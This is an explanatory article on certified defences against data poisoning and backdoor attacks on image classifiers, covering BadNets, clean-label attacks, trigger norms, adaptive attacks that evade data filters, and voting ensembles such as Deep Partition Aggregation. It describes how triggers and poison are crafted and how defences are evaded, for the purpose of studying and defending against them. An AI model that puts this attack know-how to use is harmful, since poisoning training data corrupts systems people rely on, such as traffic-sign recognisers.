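# What certified defences against data poisoning and backdoor attacks can and cannot guarantee

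## Backdoor attacks and the case for provable defences

A backdoor attack plants altered examples in a machine-learning model's training data so that a pattern chosen by the attacker, called the trigger, later controls the model's output. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing tends to miss the attack. Most defences are supported by experiments in which they stopped the attacks their designers tried. A smaller group, called certified defences, comes with a mathematical proof that no attack within stated limits can succeed. These limits might be a maximum number of altered training examples or a maximum trigger size. How useful the proof is depends on whether real attackers stay within them.

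### From a poisoned image to a wrong answer

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. Its behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. To set them, a developer collects training examples, each an input paired with its correct label, and chooses a loss function, which is small when the model's output matches the label and large when it doesn't. A training algorithm then adjusts the parameters step by step to reduce the average loss over all the examples. The model learns to use whatever features of the images lower the loss, without anyone writing a rule for what a stop sign looks like. Afterwards the developer measures accuracy on examples that weren't used in training.

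Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) showed in *BadNets* how an attacker can exploit this procedure. One of their targets was a US traffic-sign recogniser. They pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto copies of training images of stop signs, then added these copies to the training set with the label "speed limit". Only the square distinguishes the copies from ordinary stop signs, so training can lower the loss by associating the square with "speed limit".

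The resulting model classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a model trained without the backdoor, so a user testing it on clean held-out images would have found nothing wrong. Gu and colleagues then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model labelled the photograph a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

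For handwritten digits, even a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner was enough to trigger the backdoor. The researchers tried all 90 combinations of a true digit and a wrong target digit. In every case, at least 99.91% of the triggered images got the attacker's label, and error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

These numbers come from a setting that favours the attacker. In *BadNets*, the attacker ran the training on the victim's behalf, and for some of the digit attacks the researchers used that control to change training settings when the error did not converge. Certified defences usually assume a weaker attacker, who can alter the data but does not control the training. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) studied this weaker attacker using the attack success rate, which is now the standard measure. It is the share of triggered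 test inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's target label, excluding inputs that already belong to that label.

### Dirty labels and clean labels

The stop-sign attack is a dirty-label attack, meaning that the poisoned images carry wrong labels, which anyone inspecting the data could notice. To test how easily such images can be found, Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trustworthy images and used it to score a training set of 50,000 images, 100 of which were poisoned. The 300 images that fitted their labels worst included about 20 poisoned images with plainly wrong labels.

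In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class, such as birds, so the labels stay correct. This barely works if the images are otherwise unchanged. Even at a poisoning rate of 25%, Turner and colleagues got above 50% success for only one target class, because a model that can recognise a bird by its shape gains little from learning a pattern in the corner. They therefore distorted the images first, enough to make them hard for a model to classify but not so much that a person would dispute the label. This made the trigger the easiest feature to learn.

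This stealth usually makes an attack less effective. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) describes clean-label attacks as needing more poison and succeeding less often than dirty-label ones, but a survey, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), reports a clean-label method with high success at very small poisoning rates. A certified defence covers both kinds of attack if its proof limits only how many examples the attacker alters and allows any alteration to each of them.

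### Attacks that resemble backdoors

*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) describes an attacker by four budgets: how many training examples may change, how far each example's input may move, how far its label may move, and how far the test input may move. Several related attacks can be distinguished by which of these budgets are zero.

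| Attack | Training inputs | Training labels | Test input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label backdoor | change | change | changes |
| Clean-label backdoor | change | stay | changes |
| Poisoning without a trigger | change | may change | stays |
| Label flipping | stay | change | stays |
| Evasion | stay | stay | changes |

Poisoning without a trigger usually aims either to lower the model's overall accuracy or to make it err on a few inputs chosen in advance. A backdoor is more flexible than targeting chosen inputs, because the attacker doesn't need to know at training time which inputs will matter later. In an evasion attack, the model is trained without tampering and the attacker must search for a change to the input that fools it. A backdoor attacker instead picks the pattern first and gets the model to learn it during training.

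Combining a defence against poisoning with a defence against evasion does not automatically give a defence against backdoors. *PECAN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2023) reports breaking certified defences of both kinds with backdoor attacks, including *BadNets*. A poisoning proof that holds the test input fixed does not compare the clean input with the triggered one. An evasion proof assumes clean training data, an assumption the backdoor attacker has already violated. Work on proofs for the combined attack started a few years after the attack itself. *RAB* (Weber, Xu and colleagues, 2020) presents its method as the first certified training process against backdoors.

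### How large is a trigger?

A certificate that covers "small" triggers needs a definition of small. Researchers write the trigger as δ, the list of amounts by which it changes each pixel, and measure δ with a norm, a rule that turns the list into a single number. Three norms recur:

- The ℓ₀ norm counts the entries of δ that are not zero. (Strictly speaking it isn't a norm, but the name has stuck.)
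- The ℓ₂ norm squares the entries, adds them up and takes the square root, which is ordinary distance.
- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, ignoring its sign.

Suppose a greyscale image has four pixels with brightness 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4, where 0 is black and 1 is white. One attacker turns the last pixel white, and another slightly changes the brightness of every pixel.

| Trigger δ | Triggered image | ℓ₀ | ℓ₂ | ℓ∞ |
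|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 0.6) | (0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 1.0) | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | (0.3, 0.4, 1.0, 0.3) | 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The ℓ₂ entry for the faint pattern is √(4 × 0.1²) = 0.2. A defence certified up to an ℓ₀ size of 1 covers the bright pixel but not the faint pattern, while one certified up to an ℓ∞ size of 0.1 covers only the faint pattern.

The comparison also depends on the size of the image. The digits that Gu and colleagues attacked have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Changing every pixel by 0.1 gives an ℓ₂ size of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8, while flipping a single pixel from black to white gives 1. The faint pattern was smaller in ℓ₂ than the single-pixel flip on four pixels, but it is nearly three times as large on a real digit, even though each pixel still changes by only 0.1.

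Backdoor triggers take two forms in practice. Weber and colleagues distinguish triggers confined to a region, sometimes just one or four pixels, from triggers that blend a pattern into the whole image. The first kind changes few pixels, so it is small in ℓ₀, and the second can be small in ℓ∞ if it changes each pixel only slightly. A trigger budget therefore means little without its norm, and two certified defences with budgets in different norms may cover almost none of the same attacks.

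### Why passing tests was not enough

Researchers usually evaluate a defence by running known attacks against it, but a defence that stops those attacks may still fail against new ones designed to evade it. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested five data filters, which discard training examples that look unusual. The filters stopped all the existing poisoning attacks the researchers tried, so they designed new attacks to evade the filters. For example, they placed poisoned points close together so that a filter that discards points far from their neighbours would keep them. With the filters in place, adding poisoned data equal to 3% of the clean data raised the error of a linear spam classifier from 3% to 24%, and that of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%.

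These attacks used no trigger and targeted simple models, but the same thing has kept happening with backdoor attacks on neural networks. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) describes adaptive attacks on federated learning, where many participants jointly train a model without sharing their data. The attacks broke most of seven leading or popular defences, with as few as one or two malicious participants out of twenty. *TED-LaST* (2025) makes a similar point about methods that screen individual inputs. STRIP, for example, flags an input if the model's predictions stay unusually confident when the input is disturbed, but an attacker can plant a backdoor that doesn't have this effect.

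Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that about 58% considered an adaptive attacker, although they write in their introduction that such tests are "almost never" done. The two attacks most often used for testing dated from 2017, and the newest of the five most common from 2021. When the reviewers reran a selection of defences on ImageNet-1K, a collection of more than a million photographs, only one kept accuracy high while bringing the attack success rate close to zero.

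None of this proves that an untested attack will beat any given defence. But however many attacks a defence has stopped, someone may still think of a better one. A proof covers every attack within its budgets, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. It gives no protection against attacks that exceed those budgets, and an attacker who knows the budgets can deliberately exceed them.

### From average error to single predictions

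*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) was an early attempt at such a proof, though it addressed poisoning in general and did not model triggers. The defender first removes outliers, keeping only points close enough to the centre of their labelled class, and then trains on what remains. The attacker sees the n clean examples and adds εn poisoned ones, so the poison budget counts only additions. The paper aimed to bound the worst average loss on new test data that any choice of poison could cause.

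The argument replaces this intractable quantity with one that a computer can bound. First, the loss on new data should be close to the loss on the clean training data. Secondly, loss is never negative, so adding the loss on the poisoned points can only make the total larger. For a given model θ the worst poison is then easy to describe: find the single point with the highest loss among those the filter would keep, and use it εn times. That gives

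worst average loss ≲ (average loss of θ on the clean data) + ε × (highest loss of θ on any point the filter keeps).

The inequality holds for every θ, so the defender can search for the θ that minimises the right-hand side. Suppose, for example, that a model has a clean loss of 0.05 and the worst point that gets through has a loss of 4. At ε = 0.03 the bound is 0.05 + 0.12 = 0.17. The loss used in the experiments is at least 1 whenever the model is wrong, so this would also cap the error rate at about 17%.

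The sign is ≲ rather than ≤ because the argument relies on two assumptions. The first is that the training set is large enough, and the model constrained enough, for training loss to predict test loss. The second is that the filter does not remove clean examples the model needs. The bound is therefore approximate, which is a weaker kind of guarantee than later theorems provide.

Steinhardt and colleagues' results varied greatly with the data. For two image tasks, telling the digit 1 from 7 and dogs from fish, they certified test errors of at most 7% and 10% respectively, even with 30% added poison. No attack they tried raised the error above 4%. On IMDB film reviews, an attack that added 750 fake reviews to 25,000 real ones (3% poison) raised test error from 12% to 23%. The 23% is a measured error, not a certified limit. The data had 89,527 word features, many of them irrelevant, which gave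 the attacker many ways to craft fake reviews that passed the filter.

Both results also make the defence look stronger than it would be in practice, because the filter in these experiments knew the true class centres. A real filter must estimate them from data that already contain the poison. When the filter had to do this, the attacker could shift the centres, and 30% poison raised the error on the digits to 40%. With 5% poison or less, the digits and the dog-and-fish images remained certifiably safe.

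The method also requires a convex loss, roughly one with no misleading local minima where training can get stuck, which excludes neural networks. It needs the clean data as well, which a defender under attack doesn't have, so Steinhardt and colleagues offer it as a tool for assessing a defence at the design stage.

For backdoors, though, the main problem is that the guarantee bounds average loss on ordinary inputs, which a backdoor attacker tries to leave unchanged. The poisoned stop-sign model lost 0.7 percentage points of average accuracy on clean images. A guarantee that poisoning could reduce this accuracy by at most five points would have held for that model, but it would not have limited how often the model misclassified stop signs with a yellow square on them.

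Later certificates therefore apply to one input at a time. Weber and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Rose and Oprea all ask, in different formulations, whether any attack within the budgets could change the prediction on a particular input. The proof succeeds for some inputs and fails for others, and a defender can see which. An average bound of 7% on 10,000 inputs, by contrast, allows up to 700 errors without identifying the inputs affected.

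Single-input certificates also give a lower bound on accuracy over a whole test set. If a model classifies 6,000 of 10,000 test inputs correctly and each of those predictions has a certificate, no attack within the budgets can push accuracy on that test set below 60%. The true worst-case accuracy may be higher, because the attacker must use one poisoned training set for all the inputs, and a set that flips one uncertified prediction may not flip the others.

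## What a certificate states, and what it leaves out

A single-input certificate compares the prediction a user gets under attack with the one the user would have got without it. To state this exactly, it helps to treat training and prediction as one function. Write h(x, D) for the label that input x receives after the learning algorithm has trained a model on the data D. An attacker who turns D into D′ and x into x′ changes the outcome to h(x′, D′). In its general form the certificate is the statement

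h(x′, D′) = h(x, D) for every D′ and every x′ within the budgets.

The attacker chooses D′ and x′ but cannot touch h, so the theorem excludes anyone who runs the training.

Rose and Oprea's four budgets are m, the number of altered training examples; ε_f, how far each altered example's input may move in a chosen norm; ε_l, how far its label may move; and ε_te, how far the test input may move. The distance between two labels is usually 0 if they are the same and 1 if they differ, so ε_l only specifies whether the attacker may change labels. An attacker who can replace m training examples with anything but cannot change the test input has budgets (m, ∞, 1, 0).

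Most papers fix all the budgets but one and report the largest value of the remaining one as the certified radius. Rose and Oprea instead look for all the budget combinations at which the prediction cannot change, because the four budgets trade off against one another. Suppose a prediction is provably stable against 200 altered images if each changes by at most 0.5 in ℓ₂ norm, but only against 40 if the attacker can replace images outright. "Certified against 200 poisoned images" would then be true only for the first attacker.

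### Two reference predictions

Published theorems differ in what they put on the right-hand side of the equation. If D is the clean training set, x the clean input and δ the trigger, there are two common versions:

- Training-only guarantee: h(x + δ, D′) = h(x + δ, D)
- Joint guarantee: h(x + δ, D′) = h(x, D)

Weber and colleagues prove a training-only guarantee for RAB, which compares the predictions of models trained on clean and poisoned data for the same triggered input. Levine and Feizi (2020) prove a training-only guarantee in *Deep Partition Aggregation* for any fixed test input, with or without a trigger. Zhang and colleagues prove the joint guarantee for PECAN. One guarantee can hold when the other fails, as an example small enough to solve by hand shows.

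Suppose a classifier labels photographs "night" or "day" by their average brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its training set has ten night photographs with a mean brightness of 0.2 and ten day photographs with a mean of 0.8. The classifier picks the label whose mean is nearer, so the boundary lies at 0.5. The attacker may change the brightness of one training photograph by any amount, but not its label. Changing one of the ten photographs in a class shifts that class's mean by at most 0.1, which shifts the boundary by at most 0.05. The boundary therefore stays between 0.45 and 0.55, whichever photograph the attacker changes.

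The trigger brightens the test photograph. The last column of the table covers every training set the attacker could produce, on the assumption that one of the day photographs has brightness 1.

| x | δ | x + δ | h(x, D) | h(x + δ, D) | h(x + δ, D′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | night | day | always day |
| 0.42 | 0.04 | 0.46 | night | night | night or day |
| 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.44 | night | night | always night |

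With a trigger of 0.20, the training-only guarantee holds because the cleanly trained model and every poisoned one label the brightened photograph "day". But the attacker still succeeds in passing off a night photograph as day, since the trigger alone makes the clean model mislabel it, as in an evasion attack. The joint guarantee therefore fails, as it should.

The photograph at 0.42 is vulnerable to a backdoor attack. Poison alone cannot change its label, because 0.42 is below every possible boundary. The trigger alone cannot change it either, because it raises the input only to 0.46, which is below the clean boundary of 0.5. But an attacker can combine them, darkening the brightest day photograph from 1 to 0 to lower the boundary to 0.45, then presenting the input at 0.46. Separate certificates against poisoning and evasion therefore do not guarantee protection against a backdoor, even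 when both are valid for the same clean photograph.

They would add up if the poisoning certificate held at every triggered version of the input rather than just the clean one. In that case

h(x + δ, D′) = h(x + δ, D) = h(x, D),

where the first equality is the training-only guarantee and the second is ordinary robustness to evasion. The reverse is also true. A joint guarantee covers the case in which the attacker alters no training data, and Zhang and colleagues note that it then reduces to robustness against evasion. A joint guarantee is therefore at least as hard to prove as either of its parts.

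Weber and colleagues defend the training-only guarantee on the ground that the attacker gains nothing from having planted the pattern in the training data. The guarantee also needs no limit on the trigger at test time. Levine and Feizi's theorem applies to a stop sign with a sticker of any size, whereas a joint guarantee no longer holds once the sticker exceeds ε_te. If an unpoisoned model would ignore the sticker, the weaker, training-only guarantee is enough to stop the attack. But a defender can't easily check this condition, because checking it directly requires an unpoisoned model. For people in a car that drives through the stop sign, the danger is the same whether the poison or the sticker caused the error.

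### Stable predictions can be wrong

The true label appears in neither equation. If the cleanly trained model labels a photograph of a cat as a dog, a certificate for that photograph guarantees that the attacker cannot change that label. The extreme case is a learning algorithm that ignores its data and always outputs "dog". All its predictions are certified against unlimited poison and unlimited triggers, but only 10% of them would be correct on a test set with ten equally common classes.

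The methods for obtaining certificates often make a model less sensitive to its training data, and so less able to learn from them. A model may therefore have a high share of certified predictions only because it has learned little. For this reason, researchers usually count a prediction only if it is both certified and correct.

Correctness also depends on D itself. The training set is "clean" only in the sense that the attacker did not touch it. It may still contain mislabelled or biased examples, and the certificate preserves their effects too.

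### Working backwards from poisoned data

The theorem compares an attacked training set D′ and input x′ with their clean versions, D and x. A defender under attack has only D′ and x′, and may not know whether anyone has altered them. Zhang and colleagues show that the certificate is still usable because the attack budgets they use are symmetric. If an attacker can turn D into D′ by inserting and deleting at most r examples, undoing those changes turns D′ back into D in at most r steps. Likewise, when a norm measures the trigger's size, the distance from x to x′ equals the distance from x′ to x.

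The defender can therefore run the whole procedure on the suspect data. Suppose it yields the label "stop" and a certified radius r. Then the procedure also gives "stop" for every training set within r insertions or deletions of D′, combined with every input within the trigger budget of x′. If the attacker kept to the budgets, the unknown clean training set and input are one of these pairs. The defender doesn't need to find the poisoned examples or reconstruct the original data, but must assume a limit on the attack and cannot verify from the computation that the attacker stayed within it.

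The relation between D and D′ is not symmetric if the attacker is assumed only to add examples, as in the early work of Steinhardt and colleagues. Recovering the clean data D from the poisoned data D′ then means removing examples, so a defender who starts from D′ must certify against deletions.

Measuring from the poisoned dataset D′ also reduces the radius the defender can count on. Suppose that, on clean data, a prediction would withstand any five insertions or deletions, and that the attacker makes three. The prediction stays the same, but the attacker has used three of the five changes, so only two more from D′ are sure to be harmless. A certificate for two changes does not cover an attack of three, so the defender may have the right answer without being able to prove it. To be sure of still having a certificate for r changes after an attack of size r, the defender needs a radius of 2r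 on the clean data.

Researchers commonly compute certified accuracy from clean benchmark data, as Zhang and colleagues do in their main comparisons. The result is a valid lower bound on accuracy under attack, but a defender who has the poisoned data may be able to certify a smaller share of predictions.

The reference prediction also depends on how the theorem describes the clean data. In Weber and colleagues' theorem, D′ contains images with triggers and labels chosen by the attacker, and the comparison set removes the triggers but keeps the attacker's labels. In the stop-sign attack, the reference model would therefore have learned from ordinary stop signs labelled "speed limit". The guarantee covers the effect of the yellow square but not the effect of the false labels. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that label flipping can still harm their system, and Levine and Feizi describe the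 method as certifying only against clean-label attacks.

### How to count poisoned examples

Two certificates "against 100 poisoned examples" may differ by a factor of two in how many altered examples they cover, or may cover different attackers altogether. Levine and Feizi count the symmetric difference between D and D′, which is the number of examples that appear in one set but not the other. Adding or removing an example counts as one. Altering an example, even if only its label changes, counts as two because it removes the old version and adds a new one. Rose and Oprea count altered examples directly, and their attacker cannot add or remove examples.

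| What the attacker does | Symmetric difference | Count of altered examples |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 10 examples | 10 | outside the theorem |
| Removes 10 examples | 10 | outside the theorem |
| Alters 10 images | 20 | 10 |
| Flips 10 labels | 20 | 10 |

A certificate for r insertions or deletions thus covers r/2 alterations, rounded down. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs with 50,000 training images, Levine and Feizi certify at least half of the test images against nine insertions or deletions, which covers nine added images or four altered ones. A certificate for alterations cannot in general be converted into one for insertions or deletions, because its proof assumes that the size of the training set stays fixed. The stop-sign attack added altered copies and left the originals in place, so each copy counts as one insertion under the symmetric difference, and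 a theorem about replacements does not cover the attack.

The same factor of two can be hard to see when results are given as percentages. Zhang and colleagues report results by the percentage of training examples that the attacker modifies, and double it before comparing it with the certified radius. If the attacker modifies 0.1% of 60,000 training images, which is 60 images, the prediction needs a certified radius of at least 120.

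RAB limits the combined size of the triggers in the training set, measured as the square root of the sum of their squared ℓ₂ sizes, rather than the number of poisoned examples. If the attacker puts the same trigger on every poisoned image, the total is the trigger's size times the square root of the number of poisoned images. A trigger of size 0.1 on 100 images uses a budget of 1, as does a trigger of size 0.05 on 400 images. An attacker could even spread tiny changes over the whole training set, which a limit on the number of altered examples would forbid.

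### Reading certified accuracy

Certified accuracy at a given budget is the share of test inputs whose prediction is correct and whose certificate reaches that budget. Levine and Feizi point out that this measure lets the attacker use the full budget separately on each input. For example, if a model classifies three test inputs correctly, but a different poisoned example could flip each prediction, certified accuracy at a budget of one is zero. An attacker limited to one poisoned training set could flip only one of the three, leaving accuracy at 67%. Collective certificates, which bound the damage that one poisoned set can do across many inputs, would narrow this gap. The more pessimistic per-input measure is appropriate when the attacker cares about a single input, such as a particular piece of malware.

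Certified accuracy also depends on which inputs a paper includes. Weber and colleagues measure it only on triggered images for which the attack had succeeded against an undefended model. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, RAB's certified accuracy was 23.5% with a one-pixel trigger. The undefended model scores 0% on the same images by construction. A paper that averages over the whole test set includes many images on which the attack would have failed anyway, so its figures are not comparable with these. In the same experiment, RAB classified 41.2% of the triggered images correctly. The proof covers every attack within the budget, while the measurement covers only one, so the true worst-case accuracy lies between the two figures.

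Many certified defences can abstain, or decline to give a certified answer. RAB abstains if the votes for the leading label do not clearly exceed those for the runner-up, or if the certified radius is smaller than the assumed trigger. An abstention counts against certified accuracy, but it can lower the attack success rate. Zhang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the triggered input gets a wrong label and the certified radius reaches the budget, so an abstention is not a success for the attacker. If a defence certifies the correct label for 30 of 100 triggered inputs, certifies a wrong label for one and abstains on 69, the attack success rate is 1% and certified accuracy is 30%. A defence that always abstained would have an attack success rate of zero. Zhang and colleagues also define an abstention rate, which readers need in order to interpret a low attack success rate.

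Whether abstaining is harmless depends on the application. A spam filter can pass a doubtful message to a person, but a self-driving car approaching a junction has to act. An attacker may also be satisfied with causing abstentions, which is easier than changing the answer when the certificate is calculated backwards from the poisoned data.

### Certificates that rest on sampling

Randomised smoothing adds another condition. The theorem concerns the share of votes each label would get over all possible random perturbations, which nobody can compute for a neural network. The defender instead trains a finite number of models and uses their votes to calculate a lower confidence bound on the leading label's true share. Weber and colleagues train 1,000 models for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 200 for ImageNette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes. Rose and Oprea train 10,000 for MNIST and 1,000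 for CIFAR-10. Both papers set the error rate α to 0.001, so for any one input there is at most a 0.1% chance that an unlucky draw of models makes the bound too high and the certificate invalid. (The prediction may still be safe in that case, but the proof no longer shows it.)

Even a unanimous vote does not establish a true share of 100%. If all N models agree, the standard exact lower bound on the true share is α^(1/N). For α = 0.001, that is 0.993 with 1,000 models and 0.966 with 200. The certified radius grows with this bound, so the number of models a defender can train limits the radius.

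The 0.1% applies to a single input, so α = 0.001 does not mean 99.9% confidence in a whole table of results. A defender who uses the same 1,000 models to certify 10,000 inputs should expect up to ten invalid certificates on average. These errors may cluster, because the inputs share the same models and one unlucky draw of models can affect many inputs.

One remedy is to train a new set of models for every input, but this takes far too much computation for most uses. Another is the Bonferroni correction, which divides α by the number of inputs. For 10,000 inputs, α becomes 0.0000001 for each, and the chance that even one certificate is invalid stays below 0.1%. The correction weakens the bound, which falls from 0.993 to 0.984 with 1,000 unanimous models and from 0.966 to 0.923 with 200. The defender must also fix the number of inputs in advance and train new models once the current ones have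 answered that many queries. Zhang and colleagues argue that this makes such defences hard to deploy.

Both remedies assume that the inputs do not depend on the random draw. If an attacker can study the finished models and search for an input on which their votes happen to be misleading, the stated error rate no longer applies to that input.

Deterministic certificates avoid the problem because they count the votes of a fixed set of models instead of estimating a share. The defender can reuse those models for any number of inputs. In exchange, training on the same data must always produce the same model. Levine and Feizi achieve this by sorting the examples before training, so that their original order has no effect, and by fixing the random seeds.

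## Splitting the training data and voting

Levine and Feizi's Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) trains each model in an ensemble on its own share of the training data, so one poisoned example can corrupt only one model. The models vote on each input, and an attacker has to corrupt enough of them to change the result. The vote counts therefore give a minimum for the number of training examples the attacker must change.

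### One part, one model, one vote

The defender picks a number k and divides the training set into k parts. A hash function, which is a fixed rule for computing a number from an example, determines which part each example goes into. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, divide the sum by k and use the remainder as the part number. With k = 50, an image whose pixel values add up to 31,507 goes into part 7.

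The rule that assigns each example to a part must depend only on that example. If the defender assigned examples to the parts in turn, adding one example at the front would move all the others into different parts and could change every model.

The defender then trains one base model on each part. Training is deterministic, so an unchanged part always gives the same model. To classify an input, the defender runs all k base models and returns the label with the most votes. If two labels tie, the one that comes first in a fixed order wins.

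Suppose the winning label has a votes and a rival has b. Inserting or deleting one training example changes one part, and so at most one model. At worst that model switches its vote from the winner to the rival, which narrows the gap by two. After r insertions or deletions the winner still has at least a − r votes, and the rival has at most b + r. The winner is safe as long as a − r is greater than b + r, or equal to it if the winner comes first in the order. Solving for r gives

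certified radius = ⌊(a − b − t) / 2⌋,

where t is 1 if the rival comes first in the order and 0 if the winner does, and the brackets mean rounding down. The defender works this out for every rival label and takes the smallest result.

Suppose 1,000 of 1,200 models vote "stop", 150 vote "speed limit" and the other 50 vote for various other signs. The gap is 850, so the radius is 425 if "stop" comes first in the tie-breaking order. After 425 changes, the vote could be tied at 575 each, and "stop" would win. If "speed limit" comes first, it would win that tie, so the radius drops to 424. After 424 changes, "stop" would still lead by at least 576 to 574. An altered image counts as two changes because the new version may land in a different part of the training data, so a radius of 425 covers 212 altered images.

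An attacker who knows the hash function can adjust each poisoned image so that it lands in a chosen part. The proof allows for this by assuming that every poisoned example takes a vote from the winner. If a hundred poisoned images land in the same part, they can change only one vote.

The guarantee covers only changes to the training data. If the trigger is a sticker on a stop sign, the defender therefore has to count the votes on the image with the sticker, where the models may agree less than on the clean image.

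### More votes, weaker models

Even if all k models agree, the gap is only k, so the radius cannot exceed k/2. Fifty models can certify at most 25 insertions or deletions. Increasing k raises this limit but leaves each model with fewer training examples. Levine and Feizi's 2020 results show both effects. The median radius in the table is the largest number of insertions or deletions at which at least half of all test images are correctly classified and certified. GTSRB contains images of German traffic signs in 43 classes.

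| Data | k | Images per part | Base model accuracy | Ensemble accuracy | Median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.20% | 44.52% | none |
| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 |

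The trade-off works well on MNIST. With 3,000 parts, each model sees about two examples of each digit and gets half the test images wrong, but the wrong votes are spread across nine other digits, so the correct digit usually gets the most votes. At k = 1,200, the median radius is 448, or 0.75% of the training set.

CIFAR-10 is much harder to learn from a few hundred images. Moving from 50 parts to 250 raises the largest possible radius from 25 to 125, but the median radius falls from 9 to 5 because the weaker models disagree more. At k = 1,000 the ensemble is right on fewer than half the images, so it has no median radius. The median radius of 9 insertions at 50 parts is 0.018% of the training set, and the defender accepts 70% accuracy to get that guarantee.

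The median does not show that the best number of parts, k, depends on the size of the attack. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) reran both CIFAR-10 ensembles in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*. The 50-part ensemble certified slightly more images than the 250-part ensemble against 10 changes (46.4% versus 44.3%), but fewer against 20 (19.4% versus 34.0%). It cannot certify any image against more than 25 changes, while the 250-part ensemble still certified 13.6% of images against 50 changes. The defender has to choose k before training, based on how large an attack they expect.

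### When the images can be trusted

Levine and Feizi get far larger certified radii on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB against an attacker who can only flip labels. The images are then trustworthy, so every base model can learn from all of them as long as it uses only the labels in its own part.

The defender first trains a network on all the images without labels, so that it learns visual features that distinguish them. For CIFAR-10, each base model is a linear classifier on top of these shared features. The defender sorts the images and assigns them to parts by their position in the sorted list. Flipping a label doesn't move an image to another part, so it can change only one vote and counts as a single change to the training data.

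With k = 1,000, each CIFAR-10 base model learns from about 50 labels. Models trained from scratch on those images reached 23.20% accuracy, while models that started from the shared features reached 75.83%. The ensemble's accuracy rose to 89.02% and its median radius rose to 392 label flips, compared with 175 for the best earlier method. On GTSRB, the median radius was 176 flips at 95.80% accuracy.

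In an extreme case, Levine and Feizi trained a classifier to tell the digit 1 from 7 by grouping 13,007 unlabelled images into two clusters and giving each base model a single label. The classifier is robust because nearly all the learning happens in the clustering, and the labels only determine which cluster contains the 1s. It was 95.5% accurate, and every correct prediction was certified against 5,952 flipped labels, or 45.8% of the training set.

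The proof does not cover an attacker who can paste a trigger onto a training image. One altered image enters the feature training that all the base models share, so it could affect every vote.

### Random subsamples

Bagging is an older ensemble method in which each model learns from a random sample of the training set, so that the samples overlap. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, proved that it resists poisoning too. Let N be the size of the training set and s the number of examples drawn for each model, with replacement. If the attacker alters r examples, a random sample misses all of them with probability (1 − r/N)^s. In the worst case, every model whose sample contains an altered example switches from the winner to the rival. Writing g for the gap between their shares of the vote, the prediction is safe while

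2 × [1 − (1 − r/N)^s] < g.

For 60,000 training images, samples of 100 and a gap of 0.8, this gives a radius of 305 altered images. The corresponding formulas give 353 if the attacker can only insert images and 957 if the attacker can only delete them. Deletion is a weaker attack because it can take votes away from the winner but cannot add images that move those votes to the rival.

A DPA ensemble with 600 parts also trains each model on about 100 images. With the same gap of 0.8, or 480 votes, its radius would be 240 insertions or deletions, and so only 120 alterations. Bagging's radius would be larger if its vote shares were known exactly, but the defender can only estimate them by sampling, which reduces the radius.

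Which method certifies more in practice depends on the attacker. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues compared published results and found that DPA certified about 46% of images against ten poisoned examples and 34% against 20. Bagging and similar random schemes certified less than 40% and 25% respectively. On MNIST, Jia and colleagues used bagging with 1,000 models to certify 91.1% of images against 100 poisoned examples of any kind. DPA with 1,200 parts certified slightly more, 92.1%, against 100 insertions. But DPA counts each alteration as two changes, and against 200 changes the same ensemble certified only 86.5%.

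Jia and colleagues also proved that their radius is the best possible if the defender assumes nothing about the training algorithm. For any larger attack, some algorithm produces the same vote shares but fails. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, nevertheless claim a tighter radius, because their formula drops two rounding terms. Each term is smaller than 1/N^s, which for the MNIST example has more than 470 zeros after the decimal point, so the improvement makes no practical difference. More usefully, they suggest that a defender who knows that some of the data are clean can draw random samples from only the suspect data and give the clean data to every model.

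### Getting more from the same votes

DPA's proof assumes that each poisoned example turns a vote for the winner into a vote for the rival. With disjoint parts, the attacker can arrange this by targeting parts whose models vote for the winner. Wang and colleagues' Finite Aggregation makes this harder by cutting the training set into kd small parts and training kd models, each on d of the parts. Every model is still trained on about 1/k of the data, but each example now affects d models, which may not all vote the same way.

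Suppose k = 50 and d = 16, so that one poisoned example reaches 16 of 800 models. If all 16 switched from the winner to the rival, the gap would shrink by 32. If only 12 of them vote for the winner on this input, three already vote for the rival and one votes for something else, the gap can shrink by at most 12 × 2 + 1 = 25. The defender calculates this loss for every small part and assumes that the attacker will pick the parts with the largest losses.

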